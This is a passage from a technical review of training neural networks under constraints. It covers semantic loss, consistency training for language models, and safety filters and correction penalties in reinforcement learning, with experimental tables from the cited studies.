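| Semantic loss | 75.2; 28.5; 83.1 | 69.8; 15.0; 72.4 | 61.2; 59.4; 97.7 |
| Semantic loss and entropy term | 91.6; 30.1; 83.0 | 96.0; 18.2; 71.5 | not reported |
| Guaranteed layer | 100; 37.6; 88.5 | 100; 20.8; 72.4 | 100; 78.2; 96.3 |

The layer's outputs are all valid by construction, so the middle figures, which also reflect accuracy, are the more useful comparison. On these, the layer beats the semantic loss by 9, 6 and 19 points. The guarantee does not account for all of this gain, because the layer also lets variables depend on each other, whereas the semantic loss treats them as independent. Ahmed and colleagues credit much of the improvement to this flexibility. Separating the two causes would require adding the constraint to the semantic-loss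 network at evaluation, which they did not do. They did not run a removal test on the layer either.

The entropy term raised validity much more than accuracy. It added 16 points to the share of valid paths but less than 2 to the share of correct ones. For rankings, it added 26 points of validity and 3 of accuracy. A network that puts most of its probability on a single answer can produce valid outputs without being much better at the task. The validity figures are somewhat uncertain, since the semantic loss gave 70 percent valid rankings here and 55 percent in the original experiment.

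A wrong formula does less harm in a penalty than in a layer. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* explains that a mistake in the formula can make it impossible for the layer to output a correct answer, but the same mistake in the semantic loss only biases training. Labelled examples can outweigh this bias.

Turning the formula into code can also introduce mistakes. Chevallier and Whyte (2022), in *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, found that the code for an earlier penalty on robot movements did not always match the published formulas. They wrote their own version in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If one measurement must not exceed another, the penalty is the excess, and if a rule must always hold, the penalty is the worst value along the path. The functions are slightly smoothed so that they have gradients. Chevallier and Whyte proved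 that, as the smoothing shrinks to zero, the penalty goes to zero exactly when the path obeys the rule. The proof does not cover the trained network, which can finish training with a penalty above zero.

### Language models that answer consistently

Some requirements apply jointly to the answers to several questions. If a language model labels "a daffodil is a flower" and "flowers are mortal" as true, it should not label "a daffodil is mortal" as false. A mask on one answer can enforce this only if it has access to the others, but a penalty can apply to all the answers together during training.

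Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, ask the model about each fact in a rule and treat the probability of a "yes" as the probability that the fact is true. They use these probabilities to compute the semantic loss of the rule. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to "a daffodil is a flower" and 0.4 to "a daffodil is mortal". It breaks the rule "if it is a flower, it is mortal" with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the rule holds with probability 0.46 and the loss is −log 0.46 = 0.78. Training can lower this loss by raising the probability that daffodils are mortal or lowering the probability that they are flowers.

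To prevent the wrong correction, one version of the formula also fixes the premise to its known truth value. If the premise is true, the formula is satisfied only when both facts are true, and the semantic loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy on two labels. Because the rule supplies the label for its conclusion, a correct answer about that conclusion shows that the model learned the label and need not involve inference.

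In their first experiment, Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, on facts and rules about 7 entities, such as animals and plants. They evaluated it on 12,636 facts about 85 entities. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 for finding the true facts without accepting false ones, and the share of implications that the model's own answers satisfy.

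| Method | F1 | Implications respected |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| No further training, solver corrects the answers | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary loss, premises only | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Semantic loss, premises only | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary loss, 10 percent of all facts | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Semantic loss, 10 percent of all facts | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary loss, 75 percent of all facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
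| Semantic loss, 75 percent of all facts | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The second row is a late-addition test, in which a solver called ConCoRD looks for contradictions among the answers and changes some of them. Training with the semantic loss did better than ConCoRD, with no correction at evaluation. The semantic loss's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on premises is less impressive than it looks, because about nine in ten training facts were false and the ordinary model learned to answer "false" to almost everything. With training on a random 10 percent of all the facts, the two losses performed almost equally well, and with 75 percent the ordinary loss was slightly more accurate.

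A second experiment tested whether training on one kind of rule improves consistency with another in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The negation rule requires opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Reverse implication requires, for example, that if something is not mortal, it is not a flower. The scores below for forward and reverse implication use the known truth of the premise.

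| Trained with | F1 | Implication | Reverse implication | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary loss on facts | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Negation rule | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Implication rule | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Both rules together | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The model trained only on implications gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99 percent of the time. It had learned implication almost perfectly, but its handling of negation got worse. The model trained on both rules respected 84 percent of the reverse implications, which the training formula did not state but which follow logically from the rules it did. On average, this model was more consistent than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 without further training. Its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 52 to 62 (lower is better), although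 Calanzone and colleagues conclude that fluency did not suffer.

A model trained on six broad classes, including dogs and cars, was also tested further outside its training data, on questions about 432 subclasses. After training, its F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and its implication score from 0.41 to 0.80, but its reverse implication score fell from 0.84 to 0.59. Consistency therefore extended to new facts, but unevenly across the rules.

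The last test applied the models from the second experiment, without more training, to 302 trees of statements about topics such as melting ice. Some of the implications needed several steps. The models trained on implications, alone or with negation, broke fewer implications than the original Llama, while training on negation alone did not help. However, every statement in these trees is true, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "yes" would also break fewer implications. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model transfers a rule to a new subject.

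### Overconfidence when outputs are independent

The semantic loss multiplies separate probabilities, which assumes that the variables are independent given the input. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) criticises this assumption with the example of a traffic light whose red and green lamps must not both be on. If the network gives the lamps probabilities r and g of being on, the rule holds with probability 1 − rg, so the semantic loss is zero only if r or g is zero.

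If an image shows that one of two lamps is on but not which, a network might reasonably give each a probability of 0.5. When the lamps are treated as independent, the probability that both are on is 0.25, and the loss is −log 0.75 = 0.29. Training then pushes the probability for one of the lamps towards 0, even if nothing in the image indicates that this lamp is off.

Van Krieken and colleagues prove that the same happens with other formulas. Independent outputs reach zero loss only when some probabilities are exactly 0 or 1 and those fixed values are enough to guarantee the formula. For "exactly one of three is true", this leaves three solutions, each with one variable certainly true and the other two certainly false. If each probability is one third, the formula holds only 44 percent of the time. The gradient is zero at that point, but any small difference between the probabilities grows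 with training. The solutions are also isolated, so a network that has settled on the wrong one has to pass through higher losses to reach another.

This certainty is useful if an image belongs to one class and the network can identify it. It also helps explain the higher share of valid paths, since a network that is certain of one path no longer mixes the edges of several. But if the input is ambiguous, the network's probabilities no longer reflect that.

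In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) reply that the bias comes from missing negative examples. They built traffic lights from handwritten digits, with a 1 for a lit lamp and a 0 for an unlit one. A network trained only on pictures that obeyed the rule predicted that both lamps were off in every picture, including those where both were on. When the training data also contained pictures labelled as breaking the rule, networks with independent outputs learned to classify the lamps correctly.

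This remedy works if the rule is a fact about the input that can be true or false. It does not work if the rule is a requirement that every output must meet, because an invalid path is never the right answer and so there are no negative examples. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires's second objection, which matters more here, is that the original analysis covers the semantic loss alone, whereas Xu and colleagues add it to an ordinary loss. Labels can then work against the bias, though they have less influence on inputs unlike the labelled ones.

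In their counter-reply, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pairs of images of 0 and 1. The only label was whether the two digits differed, and the data contained both positive and negative examples. All 20 runs solved the task, but 11 of them confidently read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, which fits the labels equally well. A network with independent outputs cannot represent uncertainty between the two readings and still solve the task, because giving 0 and 1 equal probability for each image would also give every pair a 0.5 probability of being "different".

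A network with a separate probability for each of the four combinations can express the doubt by splitting its probability equally between (0, 1) and (1, 0). Van Krieken and colleagues trained one to do so, but they needed a loss that explicitly rewards an equal split. They acknowledge that such networks also drift towards certainty with the usual loss. In the traffic-light experiments, a network with one probability per combination similarly put most of the probability on the same valid combination for pictures that obeyed the rule, whether one lamp was on or neither was. Dropping the independence assumption therefore lets a network represent uncertainty, but does not ensure that training will preserve it.

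Giving every combination its own output is impractical for more than a few variables. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) instead produce the variables over several steps, so the variables are independent within each step but can become dependent over the whole process. They report that their method is the most accurate among comparable methods, including on route planning, and that its probabilities match the actual error rates well. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) takes a position between the two camps, which is that independence is a modelling choice and the results about its limits apply to any model that assumes it. Calanzone and colleagues assume independence in their language models and mention the possible bias.

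### Using a penalty and a constraint together

A model can be trained with a penalty and then given a hard constraint for safety. Wang, He and colleagues (2023) analyse this combination for classifiers in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*. They find that the two methods improve a model in different ways and can conflict.

The training methods differ in the weight they put on the support loss, which is computed here over the allowed classes. Ordinary cross-entropy already includes this loss with a weight of one, by Kim's identity.

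| Training method | Training loss | Total weight on the support loss |
|---|---|---|
| With the constraint on | Cross-entropy − support loss | 0 |
| Ordinary training | Cross-entropy | 1 |
| With a penalty of weight ρ | Cross-entropy + ρ × support loss | 1 + ρ |

The minus sign in the first row only cancels the support loss inside the cross-entropy, so violations neither raise nor lower the training loss. Wang and colleagues overstate its effect when they take it to mean that training with the constraint encourages violations.

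A penalty helps by ruling out models that often break the rule. This can be done with unlabelled examples, so the labelled ones are needed only to select among the models that remain. The penalty can also introduce bias. If the most accurate model available breaks the rule more often than necessary, the penalty steers training towards a less accurate one. Wang and colleagues prove that the increase in error is at most ρ times the difference between that model's violation and the lowest violation of any available model. Error does not increase if the most accurate model also has the lowest violation, and a large network with a correct rule may come close to meeting this condition.

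A constraint added after training corrects a model's violations without narrowing the choice of models. If the rule is always right, a strict constraint lowers the cross-entropy by exactly the model's average support loss. If some true answers break the rule, a softer constraint can subtract a fixed amount μ from the score of every disallowed class. Some value of μ improves the model if and only if the average probability it puts on disallowed classes is higher than the share of true answers that are disallowed.

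Wang and colleagues then give a condition under which the two methods work well together. Both are active during training, and the penalty applies to the output after the soft constraint. The result has a lower cross-entropy than ordinary training without a constraint if the soft constraint improves the ordinary model and

ρ < (L − μn)/L′ − 1

where L is the support loss of the ordinary model, L′ is its support loss after the soft constraint, and n is the share of true answers that break the rule. Suppose the ordinary model gives the allowed classes a total probability of 0.6 on every input, so L is 0.511. With μ = 2, the constraint raises this probability to 0.917, and L′ is 0.086. If the rule is always right, any penalty weight below about 4.9 is safe. If 5 percent of true answers break the rule, the limit falls to about 3.8.

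If the rule is correct and the constraint is strict, every weight meets the condition, so the penalty is always zero and has no effect. DC3 had a similar weakness because it penalised only the violations left after its correction steps. The penalty has to act on the raw output to teach the base network the requirement.

The conflict appears when someone trains a model with a strong penalty for breaking an imperfect rule and adds the constraint only afterwards. The penalty may already have reduced the model's violations to the rate found in the true answers, or below it, so pushing the model further towards the rule makes it worse. Wang and colleagues prove that this happens for every μ above zero once ρ is at least 1/(n − v), where v is the lowest average violation that any available model can reach. If 5 percent of true answers break the rule and v is zero, the threshold is ρ = 20. If the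 rule has no exceptions, there is no such threshold, and adding the constraint after training cannot raise the cross-entropy.

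## Safety filters that correct an agent's actions during training

A robot can also train with a constraint and a penalty together. At each step the policy proposes an action, such as a thrust for each rotor of a drone, and a safety filter replaces any action that would lead to a violation. The environment responds to the action the robot executes. What the policy learns about the requirement depends mainly on whether the reward is credited to the proposed action or the executed one, and on whether the robot is penalized when the filter corrects it.

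### Crediting the proposed or the executed action

Suppose a cart is approaching a wall and can go fast, go slowly or stop. These actions earn 2, 1 and 0 points for progress, but going fast this close to the wall ends in a crash. One kind of filter makes the smallest change that keeps the cart safe, so it replaces "fast" with "slow". If training credits the proposed action, "fast" and "slow" both earn 1 point here, so, as with a network behind a projection, training does not favor the safe proposal.

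A second kind of filter hands control to a backup controller, which might stop the cart. Proposing "fast" then earns 0 and proposing "slow" earns 1, so the agent learns to propose "slow" even without a penalty for corrections. In this example, the agent learns the requirement better with the cruder filter because it loses progress when it is corrected.

If training credits the executed action instead, every example near a wall has the cart going slowly and earning 1 point, whatever the agent proposed. An algorithm that estimates the value of each action, such as Q-learning, then has to infer the value of going fast there from other situations, and going fast on the open road earns 2 points. The network's shared weights may carry this estimate over to the wall, much as they carried "descend" to the wrong places in Craftax.

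Policy gradient methods have a different problem. Suppose the policy gives "fast", "slow" and "stop" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. When the cart goes slowly and does better than expected, crediting "slow" moves the three logits in the direction (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1), which makes the safe action more likely. When it does worse than expected, the direction reverses and "fast" becomes more likely. These errors normally balance out because the policy determines how often each action occurs, but they no longer do when the filter chooses the action.

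*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that on-policy algorithms such as PPO must record the action the agent proposed, because they learn only from the current policy's own choices. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from actions that something else chose, so they can record either the proposed action or the one the filter executed. If they record the executed action, the agent learns from the filter as it would from an expert.

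Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse how standard algorithms respond to such overrides. Some, including Q-learning, ignore the overrides and optimise as if there were none, while others learn to avoid overrides that lower the reward. Ignoring overrides helps if the developer wants an agent that does not resist interruption. It is less helpful for learning a safety requirement, because Q-learning has to try an action to learn its value and a strict filter never lets it try the dangerous ones.

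The usual way to restore the missing signal is a correction penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract

α × ‖proposed action − executed action‖²

from the reward at each step. If "fast" and "slow" differ by 1 unit and α is 0.1, proposing "fast" near the wall earns 0.9 points and proposing "slow" earns 1. In theory any α above zero is enough. The agent could always have proposed the filter's replacement itself, with the same result and no penalty, so the best policy never needs correcting. In practice, though, the policy learns from noisy experience for a limited time, and a small penalty may have little effect.

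### Evaluating 880 agents with and without their filter

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and training method. They evaluated each final policy 100 times, with the filter on and with it off. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft starts at least 100 metres from its target and must arrive at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforces a speed limit that tightens as the spacecraft gets closer.

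The study covers both kinds of filter from the cart example. A simplex filter switches to a backup controller at the last moment, and an active set-invariance filter (ASIF) makes the smallest change to the agent's action that keeps the system safe. Each has an explicit version, which checks the predicted state against a safe region the designers defined in advance, and an implicit version, which simulates the backup controller to check whether it could still keep the craft safe.

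In the pendulum task, the agents learned to stay within the limits even without a penalty, because the reward was highest when the pendulum stood upright. Almost all of them performed equally well with and without the filter, which rarely intervened by the end of training. The exception was PPO with credit for the executed action, whose return was 851 out of a possible 1,000 with the filter and 307 without it. In the docking tasks, this method succeeded at most 3 percent of the time, even with the filter on. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the filter intervened too often for the agents to explore other actions, but the unbalanced updates described above would also explain the failure.

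The table gives the percentage of two-dimensional docking attempts that succeeded for PPO agents that received credit for the proposed action. In each cell, the first figure is with the filter on and the second is with it off.

| Filter | No filter in training | No filter, penalty for speeding | Filter in training | Filter and correction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 60; 47 | 67; 68 | 85; 83 | 88; 89 |
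| Implicit simplex | 73; 27 | 91; 93 | 92; 34 | 73; 46 |
| Explicit ASIF | 61; 37 | 68; 69 | 96; 23 | 93; 80 |
| Implicit ASIF | 49; 20 | 78; 76 | 96; 19 | 95; 77 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter, that penalizing the agent for corrections makes this less likely, and that explicit simplex filters are the best for training. They also found that results varied widely between random seeds, so whether a particular agent became dependent was partly due to chance.

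They measure dependence by how much performance drops when the filter is turned off, and state that it can occur only in agents trained with a filter. But in the second row, agents that had never trained with a filter fell from 73 to 27 percent success when it was turned off. A good filter can prevent an agent's failures whether or not the agent trained with it. Compared with these controls, agents trained with a filter were not clearly less successful when flying without one. Those trained with an explicit simplex filter did much better than their controls, and the largest deficit, 23 against 37 percent, is smaller than the noise. The noise is visible in the second figures in the first column, which range from 20 to 47 percent even though they all describe agents that trained and flew without a filter and should be about equal.

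The effect on the violation rate is much clearer. Training with the filter made speeding more common in all eight docking set-ups. When run without the filter, agents trained with the filter and no penalty broke the speed limit on 67 to 93 percent of steps in two dimensions, compared with 37 to 51 percent for the controls with no penalty. In three dimensions, the rates were 71 to 88 percent for the filter-trained agents and 38 to 44 percent for the controls. By the definition used here, this increase is dependence in the violation rate, even where docking success did not suffer.

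The results for the two kinds of filter fit the cart example, since the agents trained with an ASIF sped on the largest share of steps. Hamilton and colleagues instead suggest that simplex filters intervene later and so leave the agent more varied experience. The good result for the explicit simplex filter calls for caution, because the filter evidently let the agents speed, so removing it changed little. With the filter on, the unpenalised agents docked 85 percent of the time but had an average return of −22.5, and the penalty for speeding is the only part of the evaluation score large enough to explain that.

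A correction penalty did not reliably solve the problem. In two dimensions, penalised agents trained with three of the four filters still sped for about 150 steps per flight once the filters were off. The penalty was 0.001 per intervention, while moving one metre closer to the target earned 0.0125, so the reward for a hurried approach could easily exceed the penalties for its corrections. In three dimensions the same penalty worked much better, reducing speeding to between one and six steps per flight with three of the filters. The fourth, the implicit ASIF, intervened on almost every step and prevented even competent agents from docking.

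The control agents trained with a direct penalty for speeding broke the limit on only about one step per flight in every set-up. Hamilton and colleagues rate the direct penalty as the most effective training method overall, and recommend the filter with a correction penalty when exploration has to be safe. The filter with a correction penalty sometimes did better than the penalised control, with 89 percent success against 68 percent in the first row, but results varied between batches, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

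They also report that dependence on the filter was more common with PPO than with SAC (soft actor-critic), an off-policy algorithm. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the SAC agents hardly ever learned to dock under any training method, so their success rate could not fall much when the filter was turned off. Many SAC agents did, however, break the speed limit much more often without the filter. The researchers acknowledge that the rewards had been designed with PPO in mind.

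### Increasing the correction penalty

Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested that effect on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure eight in five seconds. Their filter looks 20 time steps ahead and makes the smallest change to the drone's action for which it can find a safe path. The drone earns up to 1 point per step for staying close to the track, so a perfect flight scores 250. The track extends slightly beyond the positions the drone may occupy, so the task encourages violations.

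The filter-trained agents had the filter on throughout training, received a penalty when it corrected their actions, and always started from a state in which it could guarantee safety. The control agents trained without these changes, though some received a fixed penalty for each step that violated a constraint. All agents used PPO, with five training runs per setting and 100 starting points for the evaluation. The scores below exclude the penalties, and the figure after each ± is the spread.

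| Training | Penalty | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 |
| No filter | 0.01 per violation | 208.3 ± 15.5 | 229.0 ± 10.1 |
| No filter | 0.1 per violation | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 ± 10.9 |
| No filter | 1 per violation | 199.1 ± 15.6 | 206.8 ± 14.6 |
| Filter | α = 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 |
| Filter | α = 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 |
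| Filter | α = 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 |
| Filter | α = 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 |

The four filter-trained agents perform almost identically with the filter on. When it is turned off, the agent trained with α = 0.1 earns a return equivalent to about a fifth of a second of perfect tracking, while the agent trained with α = 10 matches the filtered return. Only the penalty changes between these rows, so this comparison is less confounded than most.

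At α = 10 the spread is 50, and since no flight can score more than 250, some of the unfiltered flights must have gone very badly. At α = 100 the spread falls to 19 and the average to 202, below the best controls. However, some of the controls' higher return may come from following the track outside the permitted region rather than from better flying.

All the agents, including those with α = 100, violated the constraints when they flew without the filter, although larger penalties of either kind led to fewer violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on even if training penalises corrections.

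The table also shows the effect of adding the filter only after training. This reduced the unpenalised control's return from 222 to 200, and the drone moved jerkily as the controller kept pushing against the limits. Training with a modest penalty for violations removed most of the disadvantage. The best penalised control scored 210 with the filter, compared with 214 for the best filter-trained agent, a difference well within the spread.

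A stronger argument for filtering during training is that it prevents most constraint violations while the policy is still poor. The control agents violated constraints on 67 to 83 percent of training steps, compared with about 0.2 percent for the filter-trained agents. The fastest control agent also needed 1.8 times as many interactions as the fastest filtered agent to pass a return of 200, although each training step took about five times as long to compute with the filter.

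### Training a policy to work without its filter

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) claim in *CBF-RL* that a policy can internalise safety and then operate without a filter. Their filter uses a control barrier function, a measure of how far the system is from danger. For a robot moving in two dimensions, this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, and the filter limits the speed of approach to a fixed multiple of that distance. If the multiple is 0.5 per second and the obstacle is 2 metres away, the robot may approach at no more than 1 metre per second. The filter would reduce a proposed approach speed of 1.5 metres per second to 1 and leave any sideways motion unchanged.

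Training also includes a penalty with two parts. The first is the amount by which the proposal exceeds the limit, here 0.5. The second grows with the distance between the proposed and corrected velocities, up to a maximum of 1, and is 0.63 here. The navigation experiment multiplies their sum by 100, so the penalty for this proposal would be 113 points, while progress towards the goal adds at most 20 per step. Relative to the task, this penalty is far heavier than the one in the docking experiments.

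The table shows how often each policy reached its goal in 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When tested without the filter, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than the policy trained with neither the filter nor the penalty, so it had come to depend on the filter. The policy trained with both worked well without the filter, but the policy trained with the penalty alone was almost as good. The difference of 0.8 points is smaller than the sampling error of such a test. When random disturbances pushed the robot, the gap grew to 4.1 points (91.7 against 87.6 percent), so the filter may add some robustness. Yang and colleagues do not report how much the results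 varied between training runs, which is needed to be confident of this advantage.

Most of the transfer in this experiment therefore comes from the penalty. The filter sped up learning and prevented collisions during training. When it was removed afterwards, the failure rate of the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty still rose from 1 percent to 7.3 percent.

Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, with both the filter and the penalty, then ran it without the filter. It avoided obstacles even when the operator's commands would have driven it into them, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high. With a policy trained without the method, the robot caught its feet on the stairs. These tests show that the approach can work on real hardware, but not how much the filter contributed, because the only comparison is with a policy that had neither filter nor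 penalty, and the stair-climbing policy also had other changes to its reward.

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) uses an even more direct penalty. Its policies keep pendulums and drones stable while choosing how long to wait before the next control decision, with longer waits earning more reward. If a prediction shows the system approaching its limits, a shield switches to a backup controller and the shortest possible wait. Each override subtracts 100 points from the reward, while the other rewards come to at most 18 per step. After training, the SAC policies triggered no overrides in any evaluation, so switching the shield off would not have changed those episodes. This is good evidence that the policies had learned to stay within the shield's limits in the situations tested.

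The abstract also reports that removing the shield shortened the average wait by a factor of between 1.27 and 1.84. The shield was more likely absent from the start of training than removed afterward. Overrides were already rare or absent in the best trained policies, and each one forces the shortest wait, so switching them off at deployment should hardly shorten the average. If the agent did train without the shield, the experiment shows that the shield helps training, but it doesn't test whether a trained agent depends on it.

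### A guarantee for unfiltered deployment

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) describes a filter that compares the risk of the agent's proposed action with the risk of handing control to a backup policy. If the proposed action is riskier by more than a threshold η, the backup policy takes over. In the training data, however, the episode ends at that moment with a penalty of 1 point. The agent receives no reward for anything that happens after the backup policy takes over, so it cannot gain from being corrected.

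They prove a limit on the probability that the learned policy fails when it runs without the filter:

probability of failure ≤ q + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

The estimated risk of following the backup policy from the start is q, and σ measures how much the risk estimates may understate the true risk. The discount factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards, and the failure probability is discounted in the same way. The gap between the learned policy's return and the best possible return in the modified training problem is ε.

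Suppose γ is 0.99, q is 0.01, σ and η add up to 0.0001, and ε is 0.05. The limit is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.05, or 7 percent. Achieving an ε of 0.05 requires very good learning. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the total discounted return can reach 100, so the policy must come within 0.05 percent of that maximum. A policy that falls short by 1 point could still be excellent at the task, but the formula would allow it a failure probability of 100 percent.

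A larger penalty makes the guarantee less demanding, because the general version of the result divides ε by the penalty. With a penalty of 100, a shortfall of 1 point adds only 1 percentage point to the failure probability. However, a larger penalty also weakens the guarantee for the task. The learned policy may lose return in proportion to how often the best policy would trigger the filter, and a penalty of 100 raises the proportionality factor from 101 to 200. Very large penalties may also make it harder to learn a policy with a small ε.

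The proof also assumes that in every state where the filter might intervene, there is at least one action the filter would accept. Otherwise the agent may reach states where every action is penalized, and it may choose to enter them if the rewards along the way are high enough. The risk rule of Wagener and colleagues satisfies this assumption by construction, but an improvised filter may not.

In one experiment by Wagener and colleagues, a simulated running robot had to keep part of its body within a certain height range. With a simple filter that predicted the height after the next action, the robot never violated the requirement during training, but it was consistently unsafe once the filter was removed. A robot trained with a filter that planned several steps ahead was consistently safe without it. Wagener and colleagues think the simple filter probably left the robot in states with no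 acceptable action. Both versions penalised the robot for interventions, so a penalty isn't enough if the filter intervenes too late for the agent to avoid it.

### Leaving the filter on

For a robot that always runs with its safety filter, learning to act safely without it may be wasted effort. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* gives this view a formal basis. It assumes a perfect filter, which blocks every action that could lead to an unavoidable failure and leaves all others unchanged. Such a filter never alters a safe policy, and it makes every other policy safe. The best return in the filtered environment therefore equals the best return of any safe policy, and a learner that gets within ε of one is within ε of the other.

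The argument doesn't need a correction penalty, and it doesn't restrict what a policy proposes before filtering. Two policies that propose different dangerous actions but receive the same corrections are equally good. Under the theorem, this indifference between proposals is harmless as long as the same filter remains in place.

Its experiments used a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive in circles inside a walled area. Before the car acted, one filter simulated the proposed action followed by a safe stop. Over five seeds on both tasks, this filter allowed no violations during training, and the final return matched or exceeded that of agents trained without a filter. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations. Perfect filters are hard to build, and an overly cautious one can exclude the best safe strategy.

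*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the argument to games between robots. Two simulated four-legged robots try to reach each other's end of a field, and a robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Training with the filter adds no penalty for corrections, but a correction at the wrong moment can make the robot lose, so the policy still has an incentive to avoid it.

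The researchers also trained four kinds of policy without the filter and evaluated each with and without a filter added at the end. The figures are percentages of games won.

| Training | Symmetric game, no filter | Symmetric game, filter added | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 46.0 |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
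| Limit on violations (CPO) | 37.6 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2 | 44.6 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

The policy trained and evaluated with the filter won 76.5 percent of the symmetric games and 77.5 percent of the attack-and-defence games. Adding the filter after training changed the other policies' results by at most 7.4 points in the symmetric game, but lowered one policy's result by 22 points in the attack-and-defence game. Adding a filter after training can therefore greatly reduce performance when success requires playing close to the limits, which is good evidence for training a robot with the filter it will use later.

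The policy's raw proposals still matter. Even with its filter on, the winning policy avoided violations in only 90 percent of symmetric games and 88 percent of the others. When a filter wrongly passes an action, the robot carries it out, so a policy that often proposes dangerous actions gives an imperfect filter more chances to fail. Such a policy is also unsafe if the filter stops working. A correction penalty helps guard against both problems with little loss of performance. In the drone experiment, raising α from 1 to 10 lowered the filtered return by less than 2 percent, well within the spread, and raised the unfiltered return from 31 to 211.

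## Fixed rules that compute part of the answer

Masks, projections and safety filters remove or replace a network's outputs, while other constraint layers compute part of the answer. In the energy form, a layer could compute the second percentage as 100 minus the first, much as DC3 computes some of its variables from the equations. The two percentages would then always add to 100, and the network would only have to produce the first. A network trained through such a layer can leave part of the computation to the rule, or it can give the rule a wrong input that still leads to the right answer.

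### Scoring a parent class through its child

A classifier for medical images might give one score to "stomach" and another to "digestive system". Every image of a stomach also belongs to the parent class, so the parent's score should never be lower than the child's. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, enforce this with a layer that keeps the child's score and raises the parent's where necessary:

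final parent score = max(raw parent score, raw child score)

The maximum passes its gradient only to the larger of the two raw scores. Suppose an image shows a stomach, and the raw scores are 0.6 for the child and 0.4 for the parent. Both final scores are 0.6, so the cross-entropy is −2 log 0.6. Its slope is −3.3 for the raw child score and zero for the raw parent score, so the raw parent score could fall to 0.1 without affecting the loss. Without the layer, the slope for the parent score would be −2.5, and training would raise that score.

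An ordinary loss applied after this layer can also push a score in the wrong direction. In Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's example, the image belongs to the parent class but not to the child, and the raw scores are 0.3 for the child and 0.1 for the parent. The layer raises the parent's score to 0.3, so the parent's loss falls as the child's score rises, with a slope of −3.3. The child's own loss rises with a slope of only 1.4. Training therefore raises the child's score, which should fall, and leaves the raw parent score alone. The problem grows with the number of parents. If ten parent labels are true and the child's is false, training keeps raising the child's score until it reaches 0.91.

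They correct the loss so that the child's score can replace the parent's only if the child label is true. The slopes in the example become 1.4 for the child and −10 for the parent, both in the right direction. The network now learns a raw parent score that recognises members of the parent class that are not in the child class. For members of the child class, it still doesn't matter how low the raw parent score is, as long as the child's score is high.

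Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz tested this on points in a square. The child class was a small rectangle, and the parent class was that rectangle plus a larger one. The network had only four hidden units. They say the network delegates a point to the child class if the raw child score is higher than the raw parent score. They define a violation the same way, so the share of points in the small rectangle that are delegated is the violation rate of the raw output on those points.

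| Position of the small rectangle | Share of its points delegated |
|---|---|
| Inside the large one | 0% |
| Partly overlapping it | 85% |
| Separate from it | 100% |

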